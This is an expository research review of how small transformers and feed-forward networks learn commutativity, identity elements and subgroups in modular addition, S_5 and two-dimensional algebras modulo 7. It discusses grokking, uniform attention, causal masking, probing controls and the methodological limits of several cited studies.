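A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a network can add them without knowing that order. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) study networks that receive only a "bag of tokens", a list of how many times each number occurs. For example, 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have the same bag, one 3 and one 4. They prove that a network with just two hidden units can then add any fixed number of terms modulo p without error if those units apply a sine function.

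One way to build such a network is to turn each number s into an angle of s/p of a full turn. Adding the angles adds the numbers, and whole turns drop out, as multiples of p should. Call the total angle θ. The first hidden unit computes sin θ. The second computes cos θ, which is the sine of θ plus a quarter turn, and the network can get that quarter turn by adding an equal part of it to the angle of every term. The output layer combines the two into a score for each possible answer ℓ:

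score(ℓ) = cos(θ − 2πℓ/p).

The score is highest when ℓ is the correct sum. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the total is 7/5 of a turn, which points in the same direction as 2/5, so the answer is 2. Huang and Li also show that the same two units can handle sums of every length if they have a bias, a constant added before the sine, because the bias can supply the quarter turn whatever the number of terms.

Most networks use a different function, ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Huang and Li prove that a two-layer ReLU network without biases cannot be exact at two lengths that differ modulo p. Multiplying the input of such a network by any positive number multiplies all its scores by the same number, so the ranking of the answers never changes. For example, three 1s and four 1s give proportional bags, so the network must give both the same answer, but their sums modulo 5 are 3 and 4.

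This limitation does not affect questions with exactly two operands, but it shows that a bag of tokens may contain all the necessary information and still be hard for a particular network to use. Networks with sine units can also learn from relatively few training examples. The number that guarantees good accuracy grows roughly in proportion to p, while the number of ordered pairs grows with p².

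### Uniform attention and vectors on a sphere

Experiments from 2026 built the plain sum into a transformer. If addition needs only the unordered bag of tokens, a network might not need to learn where to direct its attention, and being free to learn this might even help it memorise individual pairs. The experiments trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads and 128-entry vectors on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs for training and ten random seeds for each design.

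The first change set all attention scores to zero, so the tokens a, b and = each got a weight of 1/3 at the = sign, whatever the values of a and b. The second, separate change rescaled the network's internal vectors to length 1, so they could differ only in direction. A "fully bounded" version also fixed the length of the output vectors and used no weight decay.

With ordinary learned attention, the spherical networks generalised far sooner. The table shows the average number of epochs (passes through the training data) before a network generalised, at two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are standard normalisation methods.

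| Design, with learned attention | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 54,160 | 7,800 |
| RMSNorm | 51,240 | 7,300 |
| Sphere, with weight decay | 2,480 | 820 |
| Fully bounded, no weight decay | 2,100 | 700 |

All of these runs eventually succeeded. With uniform attention, all ten LayerNorm networks and all ten fully bounded networks reached 100% test accuracy. Their training and test accuracy rose together, without the delay typical of grokking. The sphere with weight decay was less stable. Six of its ten networks reached 100%, and the average best score was 97.65%.

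So a network doesn't need learned attention to add modulo 113. It is less clear whether removing learned attention eliminated the delay, because the uniform-attention runs also used a different optimiser setting. The optimiser, AdamW, scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients, and the parameter β₂ sets how slowly that average changes. β₂ was 0.98 for the uniform-attention runs and 0.999 for the others. The right comparison would be with learned-attention runs that also used β₂ = 0.98.

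### The same designs on permutations

The experiments used composition in S_5 as a negative control. The training set was again a random 30% of the table, 4,320 products out of 14,400. No design generalised within 100,000 epochs at the earlier learning rates, so these runs used a rate of 0.001. With learned attention, eight of ten LayerNorm networks and eight of ten RMSNorm networks generalised, after an average of 39,900 and 38,250 epochs respectively. Both spherical designs failed on all ten seeds. They fitted their training products perfectly, but their accuracy on unseen products stayed near chance.

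The sphere suits addition, which networks can carry out by rotation around circles, but it seems to hinder whatever S_5 requires, so it isn't a general aid to training. The failure on S_5 is little evidence about commutativity itself, because the spherical networks could distinguish the two orders of a product. About 1,200 of the training products in S_5 have a swapped counterpart in the training set with a different answer, and the networks got these right too.

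S_5 also differs from Z_113 in that its structure does not reduce to rotations in a plane. A useful control would be D_60, the group of rotations and reflections of a regular 60-gon. Like S_5, it has 120 elements and is non-commutative, but it can be fully represented in a plane. If spherical networks learned D_60, non-commutativity could not be the reason they failed on S_5. Testing S_5 at more learning rates would also help, since the spherical networks did well on addition at lower rates.

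Uniform attention gave a stranger result on S_5. Over five seeds, the average best test accuracy was:

| Design, with uniform attention | Average best accuracy | Best single run |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 99.12% | 99.42% |
| RMSNorm | 99.65% | 99.94% |
| Sphere, with weight decay | 2.84% | 3.42% |
| Fully bounded, no weight decay | 2.41% | 2.54% |

Uniform attention was supposed to make the networks ignore order, but the LayerNorm and RMSNorm networks must have registered the order of the two permutations, because no order-blind network could score 99% on S_5. An order-blind network could get at most 52.9% of the full table right. It could do better on the test set alone, because about 30% of the test products have a twin in the training set (the same two permutations in reverse order), and it could get all of those test products right by getting their twins wrong. That would raise its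 best test score to about 67%.

Normalisation is the likeliest explanation. Without it, the average loses all trace of order:

(E(a) + p_1) + (E(b) + p_2) = (E(b) + p_1) + (E(a) + p_2).

The two sides have the same four parts. But if the network normalises each token's vector before averaging, it divides E(a) + p_1 by one number and E(b) + p_2 by another. These numbers depend on which symbol is in which position, so the four parts no longer add up to the same total after a swap.

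For example, let E(a) = (3, 0), E(b) = (0, 1), p_1 = (0, 4) and p_2 = (0, 0), and let normalisation rescale each vector to length 1.

| | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| a then b, raw | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | (3, 5) |
| b then a, raw | (0, 5) | (3, 0) | (3, 5) |
| a then b, normalised | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1.8) |
| b then a, normalised | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

The normalised sums differ even though the attention weights are equal throughout. Later layers could amplify this difference and use it to compose the permutations in the right order. GPT-2 normalises vectors just before attention. The S_5 networks' scores suggest that they did the same, but this detail of their design is unconfirmed. Order could also survive if the network drew its answer from several positions rather than only from the = sign.

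Two checks would help to decide. Moving the normalisation after the average should make a one-layer network with uniform attention order-blind, if it reads its answer at the = sign. The network could then fit at most about 86% of its S_5 training products, because it would have to give the same answer to ab and ba, and the training set contains many such pairs whose products differ. A simpler check is to swap the operands in the existing networks and see whether the scores for the 120 answers change at all.

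If the explanation is right, the LayerNorm networks that learned addition without delay could have used order, and nothing forced them to treat a + b and b + a alike. Uniform attention would then be an inductive bias, which *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) describes as a learner's disposition to prefer one solution over another. A network whose position vectors start out small would begin with nearly the same state for both orders. This would help with addition but not with S_5, where uniform attention brought no meaningful speed-up.

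### How a causal mask reveals order

A transformer with more than one layer can also recover order without any position embeddings, because in GPT-style models each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. This restriction is called a causal mask. Irie (2025) explains the consequences in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*

Compare the inputs "a b =" and "b a =" in a network without position embeddings. This is what each position can draw on in the first layer:

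| Position | Input a b = | Input b a = |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | a, b | a, b |
| 3 | a, b, = | a, b, = |

At the = sign, the first layer combines the same three vectors for both orders, so a one-layer network can't tell them apart there. But the first layer's output at position 1 depends only on a in one order and only on b in the other. In a second layer, the = sign attends to vectors that already reflect this difference.

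Even uniform attention is enough. Suppose that each layer simply outputs the average of everything a token can attend to, and write e for the vector of the = sign. After one layer, the three positions hold a, (a + b)/2 and (a + b + e)/3. The second layer averages these at the = sign:

(11/18)·a + (5/18)·b + (2/18)·e.

Two layers of evenly weighted, causally masked attention preserve the order of the operands, which a single such layer loses. After the second layer, the first operand has more than twice the weight of the second because it also feeds into the later positions, and swapping the operands swaps their weights.

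*Position Coupling* (2024) proves the one-layer half of this for any number of heads. If two inputs contain the same tokens and end in the same token, a one-layer model without position embeddings predicts the same next token for both. Normalisation doesn't change this, because without position embeddings a token has the same vector at every position, before and after rescaling. The networks tested on S_5 had only one layer, so the mask could not have given them information about order, and their scores must have another source.

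The result also shows why the choice of tokens matters. When every digit is a separate token, addition depends on token order. Commutativity means that swapping the two numbers leaves the sum unchanged, but swapping digits between them can change it. Swapping the 1 and the 4 in 12 + 34, for example, gives 42 + 31 and changes the sum from 46 to 73. A one-layer model without positions gives the same answer after either kind of swap, so it can get at most 6.2% of three-digit additions right, 1% of four-digit ones and 0.13% of five-digit ones.

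*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that in a transformer without any positional signal, permuting the inputs only permutes the outputs, at any depth. The layer-by-layer proof assumes that attention treats all positions alike, so it doesn't cover transformers with a causal mask, which breaks that condition at the first layer. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) describes each masked attention head as keeping a running state of the tokens so far, reading it, and then adding the current token. The network's states therefore depend on what came earlier, even though it receives no position index.

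Trained language models make use of this. Irie recalls reporting with co-workers in 2019 that models with 12, 24 and 42 layers worked well without position embeddings. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), Haviv, Ram and colleagues found that such models were competitive with standard ones across datasets, model sizes and text lengths. Probes could also read a token's approximate position from the models' internal states. Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the models infer how many tokens precede each one.

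A causal transformer can recover token positions without positional encodings. If one entry of each token's vector is 1 for a special first token and 0 for all others, a uniform average over the first m tokens gives 1/m, which reveals the position m. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that suitable weights can recover a token's absolute position, and that later layers can then compute distances between tokens. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) points to a different cue. Neighbouring tokens average over almost the same context, so their vectors tend to be similar, and the similarities indicate which tokens are close together.

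### Zeroed positions in a deep network

A network with a causal mask and many layers, such as GPT-2, can get ◁ right even with every position vector set to zero. This contradicts part of what Chang and colleagues say about the trivial embedding solution. They state that a model with these embeddings fails on ⊖, ◁ and ▷, which is true if one layer adds up all the vectors.

Two layers are enough. In the first, each token attends evenly to everything up to and including itself and records what share of those tokens are operator signs. In a chain of six numbers, the shares recorded at the numbers are

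0, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9, 5/11.

So each number gets a different label for its place in the chain, even though its own embedding doesn't encode its position. In the second layer, the = sign attends to the token with the smallest share. This is always the leftmost number, because every other token, including the operators, has a share of at least 1/3. The network copies that number's symbol vector, which is the answer to ◁.

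Representing the identity element as a zero vector doesn't prevent this either. A zero vector disappears in a sum, but it still differs from every other number's vector. If the leftmost term is 0, the = sign receives no number vector, and a later layer can map that to the answer 0. The feed-forward layers can also turn a zero vector into a non-zero one, because they add constants.

So in a deep network, these embeddings alone are not enough for the shortcut. The attention and feed-forward layers would also have to stop each number's representation from passing on information about the tokens before it. GPT-2's high accuracy on ◁, ▷ and ⊖ still rules out an order-blind representation, but it doesn't show that the trained network relied on its position embeddings. One could test this by replacing all the position vectors with a single shared vector and measuring how far accuracy falls on each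 operator. A network that had learned to get order from the mask would keep its accuracy on ◁.

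## Small networks tested for commutativity, identity and subgroups

Chang and colleagues designed their questions around commutativity and the identity law. Kvinge and colleagues trained small networks only to fill in the table of a group, then looked for concepts that were not explicit in the training data. They are interested in mathematical research, where a network trained on one narrow problem might learn other structure worth extracting. Groups are a good test case because mathematicians already know what structure there is to find.

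The networks learned Z_n for seven values of n from 64 to 512, the permutation groups S_4, S_5 and S_6, and five dihedral groups from D_30 to D_240. Some were transformers that read "a b =". Others were plain feed-forward networks, which receive each element as a *one-hot* vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in that element's place. The most detailed results on commutativity come from five transformers, each trained on a random 80% of the 10,000 sums in Z_100 (C_100 in the paper). They have four attention layers, four feed-forward layers and vectors of 1,000 numbers, making them much larger than the one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues.

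### Swapped questions and questions with equal answers

Kvinge and colleagues define *symmetric consistency* as the share of swapped pairs that get the same answer from the network, whether or not that answer is right. If f(a, b) is the network's answer to a + b, then

symmetric consistency = (number of pairs with f(a, b) = f(b, a)) / (number of pairs).

The commutativity test uses only pairs for which both orders, (a, b) and (b, a), are in the test set. Neither order appeared in training, so the network can't copy the answer from one to the other. In Z_100, about 198 of the 4,950 possible pairs with a ≠ b qualify.

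An order-blind network would score 100% at every point in training. But so would many other networks, which is why the study also measures *equal-value consistency*: how often the network gives the same answer to two questions that have the same correct answer. In Z_5, for example, five questions have the answer 3. They form two swapped pairs and eight other pairs. Here is how three imaginary networks would do:

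| Question | Perfect look-up table | Always answers 0 | Links the two orders but can't add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 + 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 + 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 + 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Swapped pairs that agree** | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| **Other equal-value pairs that agree** | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

All three have perfect symmetric consistency, but only the third shows any sign of commutativity. The look-up table is consistent because its answers are correct, and the second network is consistent because it gives the same answer to every question. Partial accuracy also produces some consistency. If a network gets half of its answers right and its errors are scattered at random, its answers to two questions with the same correct answer will match about a quarter of the time because both are right. The useful quantity is therefore the gap between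 the two measures.

There is good reason to expect such a gap in a network that is still learning, because it could learn that swapping the operands preserves the answer well before it can add. Tomàs and colleagues show that addition modulo p has 2p symmetries, or ways to change the operands without changing the answer. Half of them shift an amount k from one operand to the other, turning (a, b) into (a + k, b − k). The rest combine a shift with a swap, and the plain swap is the case k = 0. To see that 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 are equal, a network has to know which symbol comes before 3 and which comes after 4, but it can match 3 + 4 with 4 + 3 without knowing the order of the numbers.

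### Commutativity in Z_100

In the first few epochs, both measures were high because the transformers gave nearly every question the same wrong answer. Both then fell, but equal-value consistency fell much further. As the networks learned to add, both rose to almost 100%, and symmetric consistency rose faster. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the networks may have a separate mechanism for matching swapped questions.

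Symmetric consistency fell in the middle of training, which can't happen in a network that ignores operand order. These transformers were therefore sensitive to operand order at that stage, as Tan and Huang's model was before it grokked.

Hwang and Park measured violations of commutativity and associativity by how far a network's predicted probabilities differed between questions that these laws make equal. In modular addition, the violation fell after the network had memorised its training data, as test accuracy rose. Across 20 runs per task, networks below a certain level of violation reliably had perfect test accuracy. They conclude that learning the symmetry drives generalisation, but the correlation alone can't establish that. Correct answers to equal questions always agree, so violations must shrink as accuracy rises, whatever the cause. Equal-value pairs would be a useful control here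 as well.

Kvinge and colleagues also compared internal states, using *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. Kvinge and another team had earlier used it on large language models. In the trained transformers, the states for a + b and b + a were more similar than the states for other pairs of questions with equal answers. This comparison is fairer than Chang and colleagues' S_com, which compares + with operators whose answers change when the numbers are swapped.

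The equal-value control does not correct for similarity that comes from shared symbols. The questions 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 contain the same symbols, while 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 share only the plus sign. Since a transformer uses the same token embedding for a symbol in either position, the states for swapped questions may be similar even before training.

Two further controls would help show whether the similarity reflects commutativity or only shared symbols. One is to measure the similarity in untrained transformers and see how much training adds. The other is to run the test on S_5, where swapping two permutations usually changes their product. If swapped pairs with different products still had more similar states than unrelated pairs with different products, shared symbols would be enough to produce the effect. Kvinge and colleagues did not make this comparison, because they tested for commutativity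 only in cyclic groups. Feed-forward networks avoid the problem, since their inputs for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 have nothing in common, and the researchers conclude that these networks also learn some notion of commutativity.

### Swapping an element the network has never seen

Someone who knows that addition is commutative can apply the law to numbers they have never used. Kvinge and colleagues tested whether a network could do the same. They chose an element g′ and removed every question containing it from the training set (199 questions in Z_100), then checked whether the network gave g′ + g and g + g′ the same answer.

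Agreement began high, again because the network gave every input the same answer. It then fell, and this time it did not recover. It stayed above 1%, the rate at which two independent guesses among 100 answers would match, but never came close to the near-perfect agreement on familiar elements. Kvinge and colleagues call the learned commutativity "not robust".

A transformer that ignored position for all tokens would give the same answer to g′ + g and g + g′, even if that answer were wrong, because g′ has the same untrained vector in both positions. The low agreement between the two answers shows that these transformers do not ignore position for all tokens. They may still have learned to treat the two orders alike for the 99 elements they trained on.

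The test is much less fair to feed-forward networks. A g′ on the left and a g′ on the right enter through different weights, and both sets are untrained, so training could not have connected them.

The agreement that remains above 1% isn't necessarily commutativity either, because networks rarely guess evenly across all possible answers. A network that spread its guesses evenly over just ten answers would give matching answers 10% of the time. A network might also largely ignore the unfamiliar vector and answer based on g alone, which would produce some agreement between g′ + g and g + g′. If g′ + g agreed just as often with g + h′, where h′ is a different unseen element, the network would be responding to g and not to the swap.

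### No sign of a special rule for the identity

The study compared accuracy on questions involving the identity element e, of the form e·g and g·e, with overall accuracy. If accuracy on these questions had suddenly risen above overall accuracy, it would have suggested that the network had learned that multiplying by e leaves an element unchanged. This did not happen in any experiment.

In Z_100, only 199 of the 10,000 questions involve 0, and about 40 of them fall in the test set, so a single error changes the score on them by about 2.5 percentage points. A clear jump would still be visible, but a small lead could be missed. Having so few of these questions may also explain why a network might not learn a rule for 0. As Kvinge and colleagues note, commutativity applies to every question in the table, while the identity law helps with only 2n − 1 of the n² questions.

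A network that can add doesn't need a separate rule for 0. It can work out 0 + 7 by the same method it uses for 3 + 4. The result shows that these networks didn't learn the identity separately from the rest of the table, but they obeyed the identity law as well as they obeyed addition in general. Calculation didn't help with Chang and colleagues' ⊕ operator, and their network did learn the rule for 0.

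In the second test, Kvinge and colleagues removed several elements from training, then asked the networks for e·g′ and g′·e, where e is the identity and g′ is a removed element. Knowing that e is the identity is enough to answer, but none of the networks could do so reliably.

### Why an unseen element is a poor test of the identity

The network may fail because it hasn't learned the symbol, not because it hasn't learned the rule. When an element never occurs in a training question, its one-hot input is always 0, so training never adjusts the weights attached to it except to shrink them through weight decay. Its vector remains essentially random. Unless the input and output for 7 share weights, the network also has to learn that they represent the same element, and it can only learn this from questions in which 7 occurs. Similarly, if questions were written in one alphabet and answers in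 another, a person who knew that e changes nothing still couldn't say which answer letter corresponds to a question letter they had never seen.

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, prove that if a change to the inputs leaves the training data the same, and the learning method treats the original and changed inputs alike, then the trained network gives the same output for both. When training starts from random weights, the outputs are equal on average over the starting weights.

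The theorem puts a limit on the identity test. Suppose that neither 7 nor 8 occurs in any training question. Exchanging their input codes leaves the training set exactly as it was, so the network's answers to 0 + 7 and 0 + 8 must have the same probabilities. Let q_7 be the probability that it answers 7, and q_8 the probability that it answers 8. The expected accuracy over the two questions is

(q_7 + q_8)/2 ≤ 1/2,

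since the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With t unseen elements, the limit is 1/t, or 10% for ten elements. The limit applies to any network with one-hot inputs and separate output weights, however well it has learned what 0 does to the other numbers.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested the theorem on a simpler task. They trained feed-forward networks to accept two-letter words with matching letters, such as AA, and reject others, such as AG. The training words left out Y and Z. With one-hot inputs, the networks did not distinguish YY from YZ. When each letter activated three of the 26 inputs instead of one, so that Y and Z could share active inputs with familiar letters, the same kinds of network rated YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY. Tupper and Shahriari ran an earlier version of the experiment in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*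 (2016) and also found that adding hidden layers didn't help with one-hot inputs.

Sharing weights between inputs and outputs removes the alphabet problem, but answering e·g with g can still require a transformer to copy a symbol it has never seen. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, studied this kind of copying by analysing an attention layer with shared weights at the start of training. Each training example teaches the layer to copy in the direction of that example's vector. When vectors have many entries, a new symbol's vector is almost at right angles to all of these directions, so the layer learns almost nothing about copying it. Adding one trainable number b to each attention head solves the problem by letting the head pass on b times the original vector of whatever it attends to.

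There is also direct evidence that a network can learn a rule and still fail on new symbols. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on logic problems of the form "if A then B", then replaced the letters with tokens that had never occurred in training. Standard transformers failed. During training, the vectors of the unused tokens had become nearly identical, and the networks had also learned never to produce those tokens. When Lazić and colleagues froze all token vectors at their random starting values, the networks could reason with the new symbols. Freezing the vectors added no information about logic, so a failure to learn the rule can't explain why the standard transformers failed.

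The held-out test can't show whether Kvinge and colleagues' networks had learned the identity. *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, a 2018 study of rules about whether symbols match, found that untrained inputs impede learning but that avoiding them is not enough for standard networks to generalise.

A better test would train the network on every symbol but make calculation useless. One could fill a table with random answers, except in the row and column of one element e, which would copy the table's headings. If some of the entries for e were held out of training, the network could get them right only by learning what e does, and its accuracy on other held-out entries should stay at chance. Another test could change the meaning of the symbols in every sequence, as Todd and colleagues do, so that the network has to recognise the identity from context.

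### Reading subgroups from internal states

The even numbers in Z_100 form a smaller group within it, called a subgroup, because the sum of two even numbers is even. Accuracy on questions within a subgroup rose at the same pace as overall accuracy, so the networks did not learn the subgroup first.

Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to answer yes or no: do both operands belong to the subgroup H? A linear probe gives each entry of the internal state a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. They used these subgroups:

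| Group | Subgroup H | Size of H | Pairs with both operands in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z_100 | even numbers | 50 of 100 | 25% |
| Z_100 | multiples of 5 | 20 of 100 | 4% |
| D_30 | rotations | 30 of 60 | 25% |
| D_50 | rotations | 50 of 100 | 25% |
| S_5 | even permutations | 60 of 120 | 25% |

An even permutation is one made of an even number of swaps. The last column matters for interpreting a probe's accuracy because, on a random sample of all pairs, a probe that always outputs "no" would be right 75% of the time for the larger subgroups and 96% of the time for the multiples of 5.

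The study therefore compares each probe with another trained on a random set of the same size. This is a version of the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which use random labels that only the probe itself can learn. The comparison is especially important for feed-forward networks, where a probe on the raw input can recognise any set by giving each member a weight of 1 in either position and answering yes when the total is 2. In a transformer, a probe at the = sign has no information about the operands until attention brings it in.

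Probes generally did much better on subgroups than on random sets, especially in later layers, where less of the original input remains. This was true, for example, of feed-forward networks trained on D_30 and transformers trained on S_5. In some runs, however, the probes did little better than guessing. They tended to detect the even permutations of S_5 in transformers that took more than 100 epochs to converge, but not in those that converged after 20 to 50. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the cleaner solutions reached through grokking may contain more algebraic structure.

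The random sets are an imperfect control because, unlike subgroups, they lack closure. When both operands belong to a subgroup, the answer does too. A probe might therefore do better on a subgroup just by reading the network's answer, which any successful network has to represent in its last layers.

How much this helps depends on the mix of examples. Suppose a probe for S_5 trains and tests on equal numbers of yes pairs, in which both permutations are even, and no pairs. Every yes pair has an even product, but so do a third of the no pairs, because the product of two odd permutations is also even. A probe that said yes to every even product would be right on all the yes pairs and two thirds of the no pairs, which is 83% overall. For the multiples of 5 in Z_100, the same shortcut would give 92%. On a random sample of all pairs, it would do no better than always answering no. One could rule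 it out by using only pairs whose product or sum lies in the subgroup. In S_5, the probe would then have to distinguish two even permutations from two odd ones, and the product would be even either way.

Even a probe that passed this test would show only that the information is present. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020, *Probing the Probing Paradigm*) trained language networks on past-tense sentences only, so tense was useless for the task. Probes could still identify the tense of other sentences about 80% of the time, as often as in networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. In a separate comparison on mixed-tense sentences, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when the networks started with random word vectors, while guessing would give 50%. The group networks had no earlier training, so this source of incidental information doesn't apply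 to them.

Finding out whether a network uses a subgroup requires changing its internal state. For example, one could remove parity information from a transformer trained on S_5 and see whether it starts giving products with the wrong parity. The result can depend on what is removed, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows for a language model. The study split the model's internal states into features and deleted some that a truth probe relied on. Deleting features that the model's output was also sensitive to changed up to 27% of its true-or-false answers, while deleting the same number that mattered mainly to the probe changed about 6%.

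Such an experiment would also be worth running on the S_5 networks in which the probe failed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds that some middle-layer states in an object-counting image model influence the count even though a linear probe can barely read the count from them. The transformers that converged early may likewise depend on parity in a form that a linear probe doesn't detect.

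## Learning speed when the laws of the operation are varied

Kvinge and colleagues looked for laws inside networks that had each learned a single operation. Another approach is to compare how quickly networks learn different operations. If a network needs fewer examples or less training when an operation obeys a law, it may be using that law.

### Symmetric operations in the first grokking study

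Power and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2022. They trained two-layer transformers on operations modulo 97 and varied the share of the table used for training, allowing each network 100,000 steps. Their finding that symmetric operations tend to need less data came from comparisons such as these:

| Symmetric | Close relative |
|---|---|
| x + y | x − y |
| x · y | x / y |
| x² + xy + y² | x² + xy + y² + x |

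They suspected that the effect depended partly on the architecture, because transformers can ignore position, but they did not test this. The later experiments with uniform attention are consistent with this idea, since the delay disappeared for addition modulo 113 but the model learned S_5 no faster.

The arithmetic of the three pairs also supports the suggestion. In each pair, the second table is a rearranged copy of the first. Subtracting y is the same as adding −y, so the subtraction table has the columns of the addition table in a different order. Likewise, dividing by y is multiplying by its inverse. The third pair is less obvious, but modulo 97

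x² + xy + y² + x = (x + 33)² + (x + 33)(y + 32) + (y + 32)² − 65,

so shifting the rows, columns and answers of the symmetric table produces the other one.

A plain feed-forward network with separate one-hot inputs for the two operands should have equal difficulty learning x + y and x − y on average, because their tables differ only in column order, and reordering the columns only renames the inputs for the second operand. In a transformer, the saving in data for x + y must therefore depend on both operands sharing the same token embeddings.

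Generalisation also depended on factors other than symmetry. The networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y, even with 95% of the table in training, but they did generalise on other operations that lack symmetry.

### Operations defined by eight numbers

Subtraction lacks associativity and a two-sided identity as well as commutativity, while addition has all three. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2026) tried to separate the effects of the three laws. A finite-dimensional algebra is a set of vectors with a product that distributes over addition, so the products of a few basis vectors determine all other products.

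One example is the complex numbers modulo 7. An element has the form a + bi, where a and b run from 0 to 6, so there are 49 elements and 2,401 products. The basis vectors are 1 and i, and i² = −1, which is 6 modulo 7:

| · | 1 | i |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 + 0i | 0 + 1i |
| **i** | 0 + 1i | 6 + 0i |

The eight numbers in this table are the *structure constants*. To multiply 2 + 3i by 4 + 5i, multiply out the brackets and look up each basis product:

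8·(1·1) + 10·(1·i) + 12·(i·1) + 15·(i·i) = 8 + 10i + 12i + 90 = 98 + 22i,

which is 0 + 1i modulo 7. In general, if C_ijk is the k-th coordinate of the product of basis vectors i and j, then

(u·v)_k = Σ_i Σ_j C_ijk u_i v_j.

Each choice of the eight numbers defines an operation, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible tables. Each law is a condition on these numbers. The operation is commutative if C_ijk = C_jik, meaning the two basis vectors have the same product in either order. It is associative if grouping does not change the product of any of the eight triples of basis vectors. It has an identity element (or unit) if multiplying by some vector on either side leaves both basis vectors unchanged.

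The network receives each of the 49 elements as an arbitrary symbol, without its coordinates, and learns a vector for it, as in the work on groups. The 48 non-zero complex numbers modulo 7 form a cyclic group under multiplication, so for such a network, multiplying them is the same task as addition modulo 48.

### Results for each combination of laws

Notsawo and colleagues grouped all the tables by which of the three laws they satisfy and sampled ten from each non-empty group. They trained a feed-forward network on each table using 20% to 90% of the products, in steps of 10%, with two runs at each percentage. The network had three layers, with 256 units in each layer except the output. They also trained transformers on the complex numbers modulo 7, but did not use these transformers to compare the laws.

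| Laws | Number of tables | Speed of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Associative and commutative, no identity | 1,741 | fastest |
| Associative only | 96 | second |
| Associative and commutative, with identity | 996 | slower |
| Commutative only | 114,912 | slower |
| None | 5,647,056 | slower |

The last three classes were almost indistinguishable. The other three combinations don't exist in two dimensions. If one basis vector is the identity and the other is e, only e² remains to be chosen, and every choice gives a commutative and associative product.

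The networks only memorised when they had little training data, but with more they generalised after a delay, which shrank as the training share grew. The times to reach about 99% test accuracy are plotted on a scale from roughly 100 to 10,000 steps. In a poster about the same work, Notsawo and colleagues describe variants of the complex numbers in which they changed one basis product, for example by setting i² to 1. With half of the products in training, networks trained on these variants generalised an average of 6,701 steps after fitting their training data. Some single changes made the delay much longer or shorter. Setting i² to 1 preserves all three laws, so even tables in the same class can define quite different tasks.

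The classes in the last two rows of the table differ only in commutativity, so they give the cleanest test of that law. Commutativity alone brought no clear benefit. This doesn't contradict the results of Power and colleagues, because the feed-forward network can't ignore position as easily as their transformer can. Although the feed-forward network uses the same vector for a symbol on either side, its first layer applies different weights to the two operands.

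### What the associative classes contain

The associative classes are small enough to work out by hand. The 96 tables that are only associative all have one of two forms:

u·v = f(u)v or u·v = f(v)u.

Here f(u) is a single number modulo 7, such as 2a + 5b for u = a + bi. Excluding the function that is always 0, there are 48 such functions f, each with two forms, which accounts for all 96 tables. These operations are similar to ▷ and ◁ because the answer is one operand multiplied by a number that depends on the other. For the first form, the network only needs to sort the left operands into seven kinds, which leaves 7 × 49 = 343 cases instead of 2,401. The class may be easy for this reason rather than because associativity helps in general.

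The count of 996 tables with an identity appears to be wrong. Any of the 48 non-zero vectors can be the identity, and e² can then be any of the 49 elements, so 48 × 49 = 2,352 tables have one. The total of 2,737 for the two associative and commutative classes is correct, so 1,356 of the 1,741 tables in the "no identity" class must have an identity. In a random sample of ten from that class, about eight would have one.

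Moreover, all 2,352 tables with an identity are versions of just three operations with the symbols renamed: the complex numbers modulo 7, pairs multiplied coordinate by coordinate, and the dual numbers a + bε, where ε² = 0. Both classes therefore consist mainly or entirely of the same three tasks. The other 385 tables really do lack an identity. In one of them every product is zero, and the rest have the form

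u·v = f(u)f(v)w

for a fixed vector w, so they have at most seven different answers. A few such tables in the sample could have made the whole class look faster.

Notsawo and colleagues conclude that an identity element tends to delay generalisation, but comparing such mixed classes can't establish this. It also can't show how much commutativity adds to associativity, because the two fastest classes contain very different operations.

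### Fewer equations and two presentations

The paper explains the effect of commutativity through *representations*, which assign a matrix R_i to each basis vector so that the matrices multiply as the vectors do:

R_i R_j = Σ_k C_ijk R_k.

A network that found suitable matrices could combine its operands by multiplying them, and a linear final layer could then identify the product. With n basis vectors, there are n² equations, one for each ordered pair (i, j). Notsawo and colleagues argue that in a commutative algebra the equations for (i, j) and (j, i) are the same, which leaves n(n + 1)/2 distinct equations. For n = 2, the number falls from four to three.

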